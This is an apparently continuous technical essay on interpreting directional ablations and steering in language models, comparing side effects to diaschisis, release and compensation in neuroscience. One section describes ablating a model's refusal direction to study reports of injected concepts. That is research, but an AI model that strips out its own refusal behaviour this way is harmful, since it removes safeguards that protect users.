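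Holding a unit at its mean activity can do more damage than holding it at zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their image-recognition networks. The units in those networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero was probably a common value for many of them. The mean can also be a state that no input produces. In the circuit above, the mean of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this input, so the circuit doesn't classify it as class A.

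Resampling can produce unnatural combinations of values that each occur naturally. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. If the first coordinate comes from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. In a language model, resampling might give the activation for a string of slang a component that indicates very formal text.

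Both the mean and the optimal constant depend on the prompts used to compute them. If an experimenter computed the optimal constant using only formal prompts, it would be close to 14, and the ablated model would still write formally, so the direction would seem unimportant. For studying side effects on ordinary prompts, the mean over ordinary prompts seems a sensible default because it changes the activations on those prompts least. Running zero ablation as well would show how much a result depends on the choice of constant.

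### Dormant pathways

A direction can also seem to carry information that the model in fact reads from somewhere else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this as an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h_2 + h_3

The output always equals x, which the network gets from h_3. No later part of the network uses h_1, so h_1 is disconnected. h_2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal operation.

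The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues studied patching, which replaces the component along a direction with the component from another input. If the input is 1 and the component along v comes from an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the number. This happens because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and patching along v uses that difference to activate the dormant value.

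Directional ablation is misleading in the same way. Projecting v out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, -x/2, x), so the output is -x + x = 0 for every input. Ablating h_3 also makes the output zero. An experimenter who tried only v would conclude that the network depends on v, although h_3 still holds the correct number and the ablation has added a term that cancels it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using a version of the task with Mary and John. They used optimization to find a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP that, when patched, made the model favor the wrong name. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100 percent means that it came to prefer the wrong one:

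| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. It would be odd for one direction to carry the relevant information when replacing the whole activation, including that direction, has no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. No part of the stream at that point is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues approximated the first test by removing the part of the direction that the three most relevant attention heads can't read.

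Directional ablation usually operates on the residual stream, which is reassuring because the stream at a given token contains every earlier update, so no signal from an earlier layer can bypass the intervention at that token. Information can bypass an intervention on an MLP by staying in the stream. But ablating a direction in the stream can still create an unusual activation that switches on something dormant in a later layer.

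Makelov and colleagues also tested a method closely related to directional ablation. To change a fact that GPT-2 XL recalls, they subtracted v(v·x) from an MLP's activations x, where v could have any length. They scored each change based on how much it raised the new answer's probability, with a maximum score of 1. When they left out the disconnected part of v, every score fell below 0.001. The subtraction could change the recalled fact, but its success was not evidence that the MLP had stored that fact.

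Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects an illusion. They see them as facts about how networks represent information, which an interpretability method should be able to find. They also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good explanations. In the small network, even the direction for h_3, (0, 0, 1), has a component that doesn't affect the output, (0, -0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from 5 into 1 along this remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remained.

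The 20 percent figure depends on keeping the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, restores the full effect. But the same happens with the supposedly illusory v, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction the output depends on. Without rescaling, v keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than h_3 does. Neither version of the test singles out v, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden values can exchange the roles of the directions.

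The disagreement about real models is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Their argument seems reasonable, and the contrast with patching the whole MLP is still informative.

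Whether "illusion" is the right word matters little for interpreting ablations. Wu and colleagues may well be right that a dormant pathway is a real part of the network's causal structure. Its existence supports the claim that an intervention can change a behavior, but not the stronger claim that the direction contributes to that behavior when the network runs normally.

### Specificity controls

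Different specificity controls hold different things fixed, so each can exclude a different explanation:

| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The operation and the layers | Any intervention of this kind would have the effect |
| Random direction, equal strength | Also how far the activations move | Any change this large would have the effect |
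| Shuffled labels | The prompts and the method of estimating the direction | Any direction estimated from these prompts would have the effect |
| Equal disruption of unrelated output | How much the model's output changes on other prompts | General disturbance of the output causes the effect |

In steering, an experimenter can easily match the strength of a random control by adding a vector of the same length. In an ablation, every direction has length 1, but the amount removed depends on the activation's component along that direction. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, a typical activation at the layer used to estimate the direction had length 12.1, so ablating a random direction would remove a component of only about 12.1/√8192 = 0.13. An experimenter could make the control fairer by moving each activation along a random direction by the same distance as the real ablation,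 |r·x|.

The random ablation changed 42 of 50 texts in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, while hardly affecting the number of clarifying questions. Many changes to a model's wording therefore have little effect on this behavior. But ablating the fitted direction changed all 50 texts in both halves, so the random control disturbed the model less. Counting changed texts is also a crude measure of disturbance. When a model always picks its most probable token, a tiny disturbance can change one close choice, and all the text after it may then differ.

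A better measure is how much the intervention changes the probabilities of the next token on unrelated prompts. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this for the strictest of three controls in a steering study. Raj estimated directions for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After choosing the layers and strengths on separate data, Raj froze 109 settings and compared each with 20 control directions of each kind:

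- Random directions had the same length as the real one.
- For shuffled labels, Raj swapped the positive and negative example in each pair with probability one half before averaging.
- For equal disruption, Raj adjusted the strength of random directions until they changed next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, to within 10 percent. This succeeded for 94.7 percent of them.

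On questions with two possible answers, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95 percent interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average change for each control was close to zero, so neither the size of the intervention nor general disruption can explain an effect this large.

The controls differ in a way their averages do not show. The real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of effects from random directions of equal length in 96 percent of settings. It exceeded the same percentile for shuffled-label directions in only 72.5 percent of settings overall and 53 percent in Llama 3.1. Shuffled-label directions are built from differences between real activations, so they probably lie where activations vary most and the model is most sensitive. They can strongly increase or decrease a behavior, and these opposite effects cancel in the average.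 With only 20 directions per control, the percentiles are rough, and Raj treats them as descriptive. Still, researchers studying side effects should look at the spread of the control effects as well as their mean.

These controls concern the behavior each direction was meant to change, but side effects need their own comparison. Suppose ablating a formality direction changes formality and lowers arithmetic scores by 10 points, while ablating random directions with equal disruption also lowers arithmetic by 10 points but does not change formality. The drop in arithmetic is then expected from disturbance alone, although the effect on formality is specific to the direction.

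### General loss of ability

An intervention that damages the model as a whole will impair almost any ability an experimenter tests. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They used six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then set 1 percent of the weights to zero, choosing weights that were important in all three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60.32 percent. They interpret this drop as evidence that a compact shared core is necessary for the match between model and brain.

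In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the same lesion raised perplexity on ordinary English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. Guessing completely at random from this model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the lesioned model predicts text far worse than chance. It would be surprising if its activations still predicted brain activity well, so the fall in that prediction is weak evidence of what the removed weights in particular contributed.

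Cui and colleagues also compared the lesioned models with randomly ablated ones. This controls for the removal of weights, but a random ablation that leaves the model working can't show the effects of a collapse in the model's function. Their lesions of weights important for a single language are more informative, because they largely preserved the model's overall function and mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. General damage doesn't easily explain a loss that depends on which language's weights were removed.

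Smaller losses are easier to overlook. Raj limited the strength of steering to keep accuracy losses on three standard tests within a chosen limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that was not among the three, still fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63 percent. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decline. Even so, an experimenter who checked only the three protected tests would have missed the average loss. Errors in the model file or the software can also cause general losses that are unrelated to the direction.

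Components that matter for many tasks can also look specific to one if the only control is removing random components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing random ones of the same number and kind. But removing the components identified for a different task was nearly as harmful. With one method of selecting components, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' sets, and with another method the difference was 5.4 points. The sets consisted largely of the same MLPs, which apparently matter for almost everything the models do. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

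Comparing the ablation of a formality direction with the ablation of random directions shows at most that the formality direction matters more than an arbitrary one. Ablating directions fitted to unrelated behaviors, such as translation or sentiment, would show whether a side effect is specific to the formality direction or results from removing any direction the model uses heavily.

### From a specific effect to a mechanism

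Raj cautions that a specific effect doesn't make the direction "a unique mechanistic representation" of the behavior. Several different directions may pass the same controls. Jalal-Kamali's two directions, fitted to different halves of the data, both reduced clarifying questions when ablated. Their cosine similarity was high, at 0.82, but each still had a component of length 0.57 at right angles to the other. Another estimation method gave two directions with a cosine of only 0.29, although both separated the prompts that led to clarifying questions from the rest about as well. At most one of these directions can be exactly the one the model uses, if it uses a single direction at all.

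A control also can't show which difference between the prompts a direction represents. The vector that Yuan and Vlachos added for logical reasoning would probably have outperformed random directions of any strength, since it reliably produced the answer "contradiction". Shuffling the labels wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it removes the unintended difference along with the intended one.

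Comparisons with random directions can also be unfair, because researchers often choose the direction they test for its large effect but don't select the random ones. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the MLP in GPT-2 with random numbers and searched again, they found a direction that affected the model's behavior even more than the original had. Its effect would easily exceed that of a random direction, even though an MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names. When a direction comes from optimization, a fair control has to repeat the whole search in a network where the proposed mechanism can't exist.

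## Effects on intact parts of the system

Suppose ablating a formality direction r lowers a model's arithmetic scores, but equally disruptive random ablations do not. General disturbance can't explain the loss, but the model may still not use formality when it does arithmetic. A component that helps with arithmetic may need a steady input along r to stay in its working range, which the ablation removes. The equivalent in the brain is diaschisis, a change of function in an intact part because its input from a damaged part has changed.

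### Diaschisis in the brain

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term "diaschisis" in 1902 and defined it most fully in 1914. *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014) lists the elements of this definition: a local lesion, a loss of excitability elsewhere, a broken connection that causes the loss, and improvement over time. Von Monakow distinguished diaschisis from swelling and poor circulation, which affect the brain more widely. Diaschisis occurs only where nerve fibers from the damaged area end (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004, *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*).

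Von Monakow concluded that locating a symptom is different from locating a function. For example, damage to the right side of the brain sometimes impairs speech for a while in right-handed people, although their speech depends mainly on the left side. He proposed that the damage temporarily depresses the matching area on the left. Inferring the function's location from the symptom would therefore wrongly place speech on the right. He advised drawing conclusions only from symptoms that remain after diaschisis has worn off, and he warned that distant areas might contribute even to those.

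Diaschisis is common after strokes. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) combined 66 studies with 3,021 patients and estimated that 53 percent had reduced blood flow, metabolism or activity in an intact area connected to the damaged one. This doesn't always affect behavior. Damage to one side of the cortex often lowers metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, but according to Carrera and Tononi, researchers have found no definite symptom of this. Damage to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, can however cause much the same deficits as damage to the areas of cortex it connects to. Similarly, if an ablation in a language model changes the activity of a later component, that change may or may not be what caused a side effect.

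Diaschisis can also depend on the task. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes SM, a man who has great difficulty recognizing objects after an injury to about one cubic centimeter of the right side of his brain. In earlier scans, the matching area on the left responded normally when SM only looked at objects, but clearly abnormally when he had to tell them apart. A control task that makes few demands on a component could therefore miss a disturbance that a harder task would reveal.

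### Lost information and lost drive

A small example shows how diaschisis differs from other ways of losing an ability. Suppose that a later component in a language model has the output

y = max(0, s + b - 5)

The input s signals that the prompt requires arithmetic, and equals 3 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on others. The other input, b, comes from the activation's projection onto r and equals 4 on every prompt. The component's output is 2 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on others. Ablating r sets b to 0, which makes the output 0 on every prompt. This is diaschisis, because the component no longer responds even though its weights are unchanged and it still receives s.

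Suppose s itself lies along r. Ablating r then removes the signal that distinguishes arithmetic prompts from others. The components that compute s and those that use it are intact, but s no longer gets from one to the other. Neurologists call this a disconnection. It differs from diaschisis because the receiving component loses information it needs, not just a steady input.

An ability can also disappear because the damaged part performed it, as when an experimenter ablates an attention head that does some of the arithmetic. A direction doesn't compute anything, so the closest equivalent is the loss of behaviors that use the information it carries, such as formal writing in the case of r. A directional ablation always interrupts communication between components, so to interpret a side effect, we need to know whether the interruption removed information or only drive.

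### Silencing an area and destroying it

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how easily diaschisis can mislead researchers trying to locate a function. Earlier experiments had shown that each of two learned skills survived permanent damage to a particular brain area. Otchy and colleagues silenced that area temporarily instead.

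The first skill was pressing a lever twice with a set interval, usually 700 milliseconds, between presses. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Rats keep this skill after permanent lesions of motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The share of attempts with the right timing dropped sharply, and the paw movements lost their usual form. The drug did more harm than the lesions, though the researchers estimated that it affected a much smaller volume. One of these rats later received a permanent lesion and performed normally ten days afterward. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, so adding activity can have the same kind of effect as removing it.

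The second skill was the courtship song of zebra finches. A brain area called Nif excites another called HVC, which generates the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded. These songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or the songs of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on song, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

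Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side. In four birds, the lesion removed more than 80 percent of Nif. Activity in HVC between songs fell dramatically and recovered over the following hours. The pattern of activity during song also changed, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity pattern differed from the original no more than expected from normal drift in the recordings. Lesions that destroyed more of Nif changed HVC activity more, which suggests that the loss of input, not the electric current used to make the lesion, caused the change.

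Those four birds sang while recovering, so practice may have helped them. But the birds with lesions on both sides did not sing until the second day, and the rats had no access to the lever between the lesion and the test. Both groups performed well as soon as they tried, so practice doesn't seem necessary. The downstream-area explanation for the rats is an inference, since the researchers did not record activity there.

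Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC recovered because its neurons regulate their own activity. They simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, in which each group excites the next and all receive input from Nif. When they removed that input, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. They then let each neuron adjust its threshold to bring its activity back toward the earlier level, and the chain recovered without any input from Nif. The simulation predicted that birds would sing more slowly and break off more songs soon after the lesion, and they did. Other explanations are possible, but this one is plausible and simple. In the arithmetic example, the component would recover in the same way if its threshold fell from 5 to 1.

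### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive for a behavior if the behavior depends on its activity in the short term but gets no essential information or computation from it. An instructive area provides information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. An area can be permissive for one behavior and instructive for another. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but young birds need it to learn a song by imitation. Rats likewise need motor cortex to learn the lever task.

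In the arithmetic example, r has a permissive role if b is the same on every prompt. Lowering the threshold then fully restores the output, to 2 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on others. If r instead carries s, its role is instructive, and no threshold can restore the output because the component receives the same input on both kinds of prompt.

Recovery after a lesion does not always mean that the lost area was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, point out that other circuits can take over from an instructive area, and that an animal may learn to solve the task with different cues.

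Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, found a probable case of this. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials severely impaired detection. They then silenced it throughout every session, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When they returned to silencing it on only a third of the trials, the impairment came back. The recovery alone would have suggested a permissive role, but given both results, they concluded that mice normally rely on visual cortex for this task and can switch to another area when it is unavailable.

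Readjustment of the kind seen in HVC doesn't explain these results well. Visual cortex was active between sessions, so a readjustment to its absence should have worn off, and the mice should have begun each session badly. Instead, they began about as well as they had finished the previous one. This holds only if a readjustment would wear off within a day, which seems reasonable but is not certain.

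### Testing for lost drive in a language model

Because no training follows an ablation, the model can't readjust, apart from any compensation within a single forward pass. In this respect it is like a finch minutes after the injection. Ablations therefore resemble temporary silencing more than permanent lesions, even when the change to the model is permanent. A side effect that would disappear after a small readjustment looks the same as one that reflects a real need for information.

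Two proposed tests could tell these cases apart. One restores normal activity in a later component, and the other lets the ablated model readjust.

To restore the suspected component's activity, the experimenter copies its output from the intact model's run on an arithmetic prompt into the ablated model's run on the same prompt. If arithmetic recovers while the model's writing stays just as informal, the side effect passes through this component. However, the copied output also reflects any information the component received along the ablated direction r, so the recovery alone doesn't show whether r had a permissive role.

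A variation can separate drive from information. The experimenter gives the suspected component a stream whose projection onto r is set to its average value, which is 4 in the example, while every other part of the model reads the ablated stream. If this restores arithmetic, r had a permissive role there, because the average carries no information about any particular prompt. If arithmetic doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because the average over all prompts may be too low for the component to work on arithmetic prompts. Projecting to the mean does the same for the whole model at once and is much easier.

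For the readjustment test, the experimenter leaves the ablation in place, trains the model briefly on neutral text that contains no arithmetic, and then tests arithmetic again. If the training can change all the weights, the model may develop another way of doing arithmetic, much as the mice apparently found another way to detect faint patterns. Restricting training to constants, such as the thresholds of MLP neurons, makes this less likely, because a constant can't supply missing information about a prompt, though it could activate a dormant pathway that does.

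Training on text without arithmetic may also fail to repair a component that only arithmetic uses. Finches probably don't have this problem, because in the proposed explanation each neuron responds to its own level of activity and not to errors in the song. A closer equivalent would be to shift each neuron's threshold, without training, until its average input relative to the threshold matches that in the intact model. On neutral prompts in the example, the input is 1 below the threshold before the ablation and 5 below it afterward. Lowering the threshold by 4 restores the original difference, and arithmetic recovers even though the adjustment used no arithmetic prompts.

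Either version needs controls. The experimenter should make the same kind of adjustment to the intact model to check whether it changes arithmetic by itself. It would also help to ablate a direction that clearly carries information needed for arithmetic, such as which operation to perform. If the adjustment restored arithmetic in that case too, recovery would be poor evidence that the original direction has a permissive role.

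### Release

Diaschisis usually weakens an ability. An ablation can also make a behavior appear or become stronger by removing something that suppressed it, an effect neurologists call release.

The best-known example from lesion research is the Sprague effect, described in *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*. In work reported in 1966, Sprague studied cats that had lost a large area of visual cortex on one side of the brain and no longer responded to things on the opposite side of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and turn toward visual targets, from the undamaged side, and the cats partly regained their responses. Cutting the fibers that connect the two colliculi had a similar effect.

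Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the undamaged side had been inhibiting the other one. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* adds that damage to visual cortex impairs intact visual circuits on the same side, particularly the colliculus. On this account, the cortical lesion causes blindness partly by impairing these intact circuits (diaschisis), and the second lesion relieves it by removing the inhibition (release).

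The visual ability that returned must depend on parts of the brain that survived both lesions. Its return does not show that the function of a colliculus is to cause blindness. Similarly, if ablating a direction releases a behavior in a language model, the model can produce that behavior without the direction, although the direction may have been suppressing it.

Changes in intact parts of a system can also have explanations other than release. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* reports that temporarily silencing the relay from the eyes to visual cortex stopped neurons in the colliculus on the same side from responding to visual stimuli. If inhibition from the opposite colliculus had been responsible, silencing that colliculus should have restored at least some responses, but it didn't. The neurons seem to have lost an input they needed. In a language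 model, an increase in some behavior after an ablation, such as the higher ratings of mind that Kim and colleagues found, could be release, but it could also come from a general tendency to agree or from the unusual activations that the ablation creates.

### Detecting injected concepts

The most detailed evidence for release after a directional ablation comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Macar and colleagues studied whether a model can tell that someone has altered its activations. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, they took the activation for a request to talk about the concept and subtracted the average activations for unrelated words. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a chat model from Google, partway through its 62 layers. In the prompt, they told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half of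 the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Another model judged the answers, counting incoherent ones as failures to detect. With a fairly weak injection, ablating the refusal direction raised the share of injection trials on which Gemma reported an injected thought from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. False alarms, where Gemma reported a thought without an injection, rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The share of injection trials on which Gemma both reported a thought and named the concept correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent.

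Macar and colleagues think that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial suppresses reports of detection. If so, the mechanism for detection should survive the ablation. To find it, they decomposed the computations of Gemma's MLPs into features. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No" and is active by default. Injecting a concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and make "Yes" more likely. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection at a stronger injection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Detection in the intact model is therefore also a kind of release, because the injected concept suppresses features that would otherwise produce a denial.

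The ablation left this circuit largely unchanged. The main gate was still most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger. The MLP in layer 45 still contributed most to detection. Some of the earlier features were less closely related to detection than before, so the ablated model may also use other evidence. But the main gate doesn't depend on the refusal direction, which fits the idea that the direction suppresses reports of detection without being part of the detection mechanism.

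The base model, from which Google trained the chat model, claimed to detect a thought on 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and on about the same share of trials with one, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. Its main gate also responded much more weakly to injections. The ablated chat model had far fewer false alarms, and its reports distinguished the two kinds of trial, so the ablation didn't simply undo the chat model's training.

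Macar and colleagues repeated the ablation in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In every model, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates widened at some combinations of layer and injection strength. The largest increase in each model ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma. Random directions of matched magnitude mostly produced no improvement, so general disturbance probably doesn't explain the increases. Their sizes are less certain, because they are the best results from many combinations, and each combination had only 10 trials without an injection, so a single false alarm would change the estimated false-alarm rate by 10 points.

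A separate experiment produced a similar result without ablation. The researchers fine-tuned the five models to prefer one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs. In one set, the preferred answers affirmed having internal states and the others denied it. In another, the preferred answers affirmed something that plays the same role as a human feeling. With the weaker injection, training on the second set widened the gap between detections and false alarms in all five models, and training on the first did so in four. False alarms stayed near zero.

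Two comparison sets changed only the style of the answers. Emotional language raised detections but also greatly increased false alarms, and tentative language had no effect. The content of the denial therefore seems to matter more than the tone. Unusual activations from a projection can't explain the results of this experiment. But, as with the ablation, a model trained to affirm internal states may simply be more willing to say that it has detected one.

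### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how willing they are to say yes. Suppose every trial produces some internal evidence for an injection, and the model outputs "yes" when that evidence exceeds a criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both correct detections and false alarms, even if the evidence is no better.

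In the standard version of the theory, the evidence follows a normal distribution in both kinds of trial, with the same spread but a higher average when there is an injection. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

H is the share of injection trials on which the model outputs "yes", F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

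Macar and colleagues do not report d', but it can be estimated from their percentages. After the ablation,

d' = z(0.638) - z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81

with the sum taken before rounding. The value before the ablation is harder to estimate because z(0) is minus infinity, which would make sensitivity infinite. An observed rate of zero really means that the true rate is low, and d' depends heavily on how low. The table shows three possibilities. The last column gives the false-alarm rate we would expect after the ablation if sensitivity had stayed the same and the model had only become more willing to say yes.

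| Assumed false-alarm rate before | d' before | d' after | False alarms expected from willingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.81 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 | 6.7% |
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 1.81 | 1.7% |

If the true false-alarm rate before the ablation was 0.5 percent, the ablation improved sensitivity considerably. If it was 0.1 percent, a greater willingness to say yes can explain almost all of the result, since that alone predicts a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent after the ablation, and the observed rate was 7.3 percent. If it was lower still, the ablation reduced sensitivity. Much of the rise in detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent could therefore reflect a change in willingness. Ruling out a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent at the 95 percent level takes about 600 trials without a false alarm, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

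These estimates depend on assumed distributions that are unlikely to be exactly right. At the stronger injection, Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63, so the evidence probably varies more between injection trials than the standard model allows. If the spread of the evidence was 1.5 times as large on injection trials as on the others, willingness alone would explain the results only if the original false-alarm rate was about 0.006 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would then imply a gain in sensitivity.

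False alarms also depend on the trial number given in the prompt. The rate of zero applies to trials numbered 1 to 10, but some higher numbers cause false reports. "Trial 30" reliably makes the model claim to detect a thought about apples, which a smooth distribution of evidence would not predict.

Another of their experiments shows a clearer gain in sensitivity. They trained a single vector on examples in which the right answer was yes with an injection and no without one, and added it to the model's activations on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by 74.7 points, still without false alarms. If the model had only become more willing to say yes, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 0.1 percent to at least 21 percent under the standard assumptions. The model must therefore have had better evidence than its usual answers revealed.

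Of the additional detections after the ablation, about 37 percent came with the correct concept, far more than guessing could produce. This doesn't settle what the ablation changed, because an injected concept makes related words more likely whether or not the model detects anything unusual. A model that became more willing to say yes would therefore often name the right concept too.

Greater willingness to report would still be a form of release, because the refusal direction would have held back reports that the model could otherwise make. But the direction would then affect whether the model reports a thought, not whether it detects one. Refusing a request and denying an injected thought might share a late step that favors declining or denying, while the mechanisms that recognize a harmful request and an altered activation remain separate.

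A task without a yes-or-no answer would help decide between these possibilities. The experimenter could inject a concept into one of two sentences and ask which one, so a general tendency to say yes would give no advantage. Macar and colleagues cite work by Victor Godet in which a model performed above chance on a detection task of this kind, without yes-or-no answers. Under the standard assumptions, the expected accuracy with two options is the standard normal probability below d'/√2. If the false-alarm rate before the ablation was 0.5 percent, accuracy should rise from about 83 to 90 percent after it. If the rate was 0.1 percent, accuracy should be about 90 percent both before and after.

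## Compensation and the meaning of a small effect

If ablating a direction barely changes a model's arithmetic, the intact model may still use that direction for arithmetic. Other parts of the model may make up for the loss, which neurologists call compensation. The measured deficit is then smaller than the direction's normal contribution.

Eye movements in monkeys are a good example. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) explains that monkeys that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble making these movements, while monkeys that lose both have lasting trouble. Someone who tested a monkey long after it had lost only the colliculus would find little wrong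 and might conclude that the colliculus plays no part in eye movements.

When researchers temporarily silenced the colliculus with lidocaine and then stimulated the frontal eye field, the eyes didn't move in about half of the cases, and in the rest their landing points varied more than usual. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the two areas form independent routes. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one area can take over from the other only after a delay. Recovery from diaschisis might also explain the delay.

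### Three kinds of compensation

"Compensation" can refer to three different things. Suppose a correct answer requires a signal of at least 2 and part A supplies 3.

- **Redundancy:** Part B also supplies 3 all the time. Losing A lowers the signal from 6 to 3, which is still enough.
- **Immediate adjustment:** B supplies nothing while A is active, but supplies 3 as soon as A's signal is missing. B's connections are the same as before, and only its input has changed.
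- **Reorganization:** B supplies nothing at first. Healing or learning then changes its connections until it supplies 3.

Accuracy is the same in all three cases once compensation is complete. The size of the signal can reveal redundancy, because the signal falls from 6 to 3, but a full adjustment leaves the signal at 3. Recording a model's margins as well as its answers can therefore reveal redundancy, but not always adjustment.

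In a simulation, an experimenter can separate redundancy from relearning by testing the damaged network before any retraining. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues trained networks on the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects. Each network had two halves, representing the left and right anterior temporal lobes. They removed connections from one half, or the same total number from both. Even without retraining, losing one half completely did much less harm than losing half of the connections on each side. Retraining further reduced the harm from one-sided damage.

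They explain this by how damage affects a half's output. Removing connections distorts the output but also weakens it, so a badly damaged half has little influence on the result. In a simplified version of the network, let L and R be the fractions of connections that remain on the left and right. Their equations imply that the match between the pattern for an object's name and the pattern for its picture, which is 1 in the intact network, becomes

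(L² + R²) / (L + R)

This value is 1 if one half is intact and the other is gone, and 0.5 if each half keeps 50 percent of its connections. The small effect of removing one half is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on the two halves together.

### Self-repair in language models

Compensation within a single forward pass of an ablated model is called self-repair. Researchers first noticed it while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the attention heads that supply the right name, other heads supplied it instead. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout.

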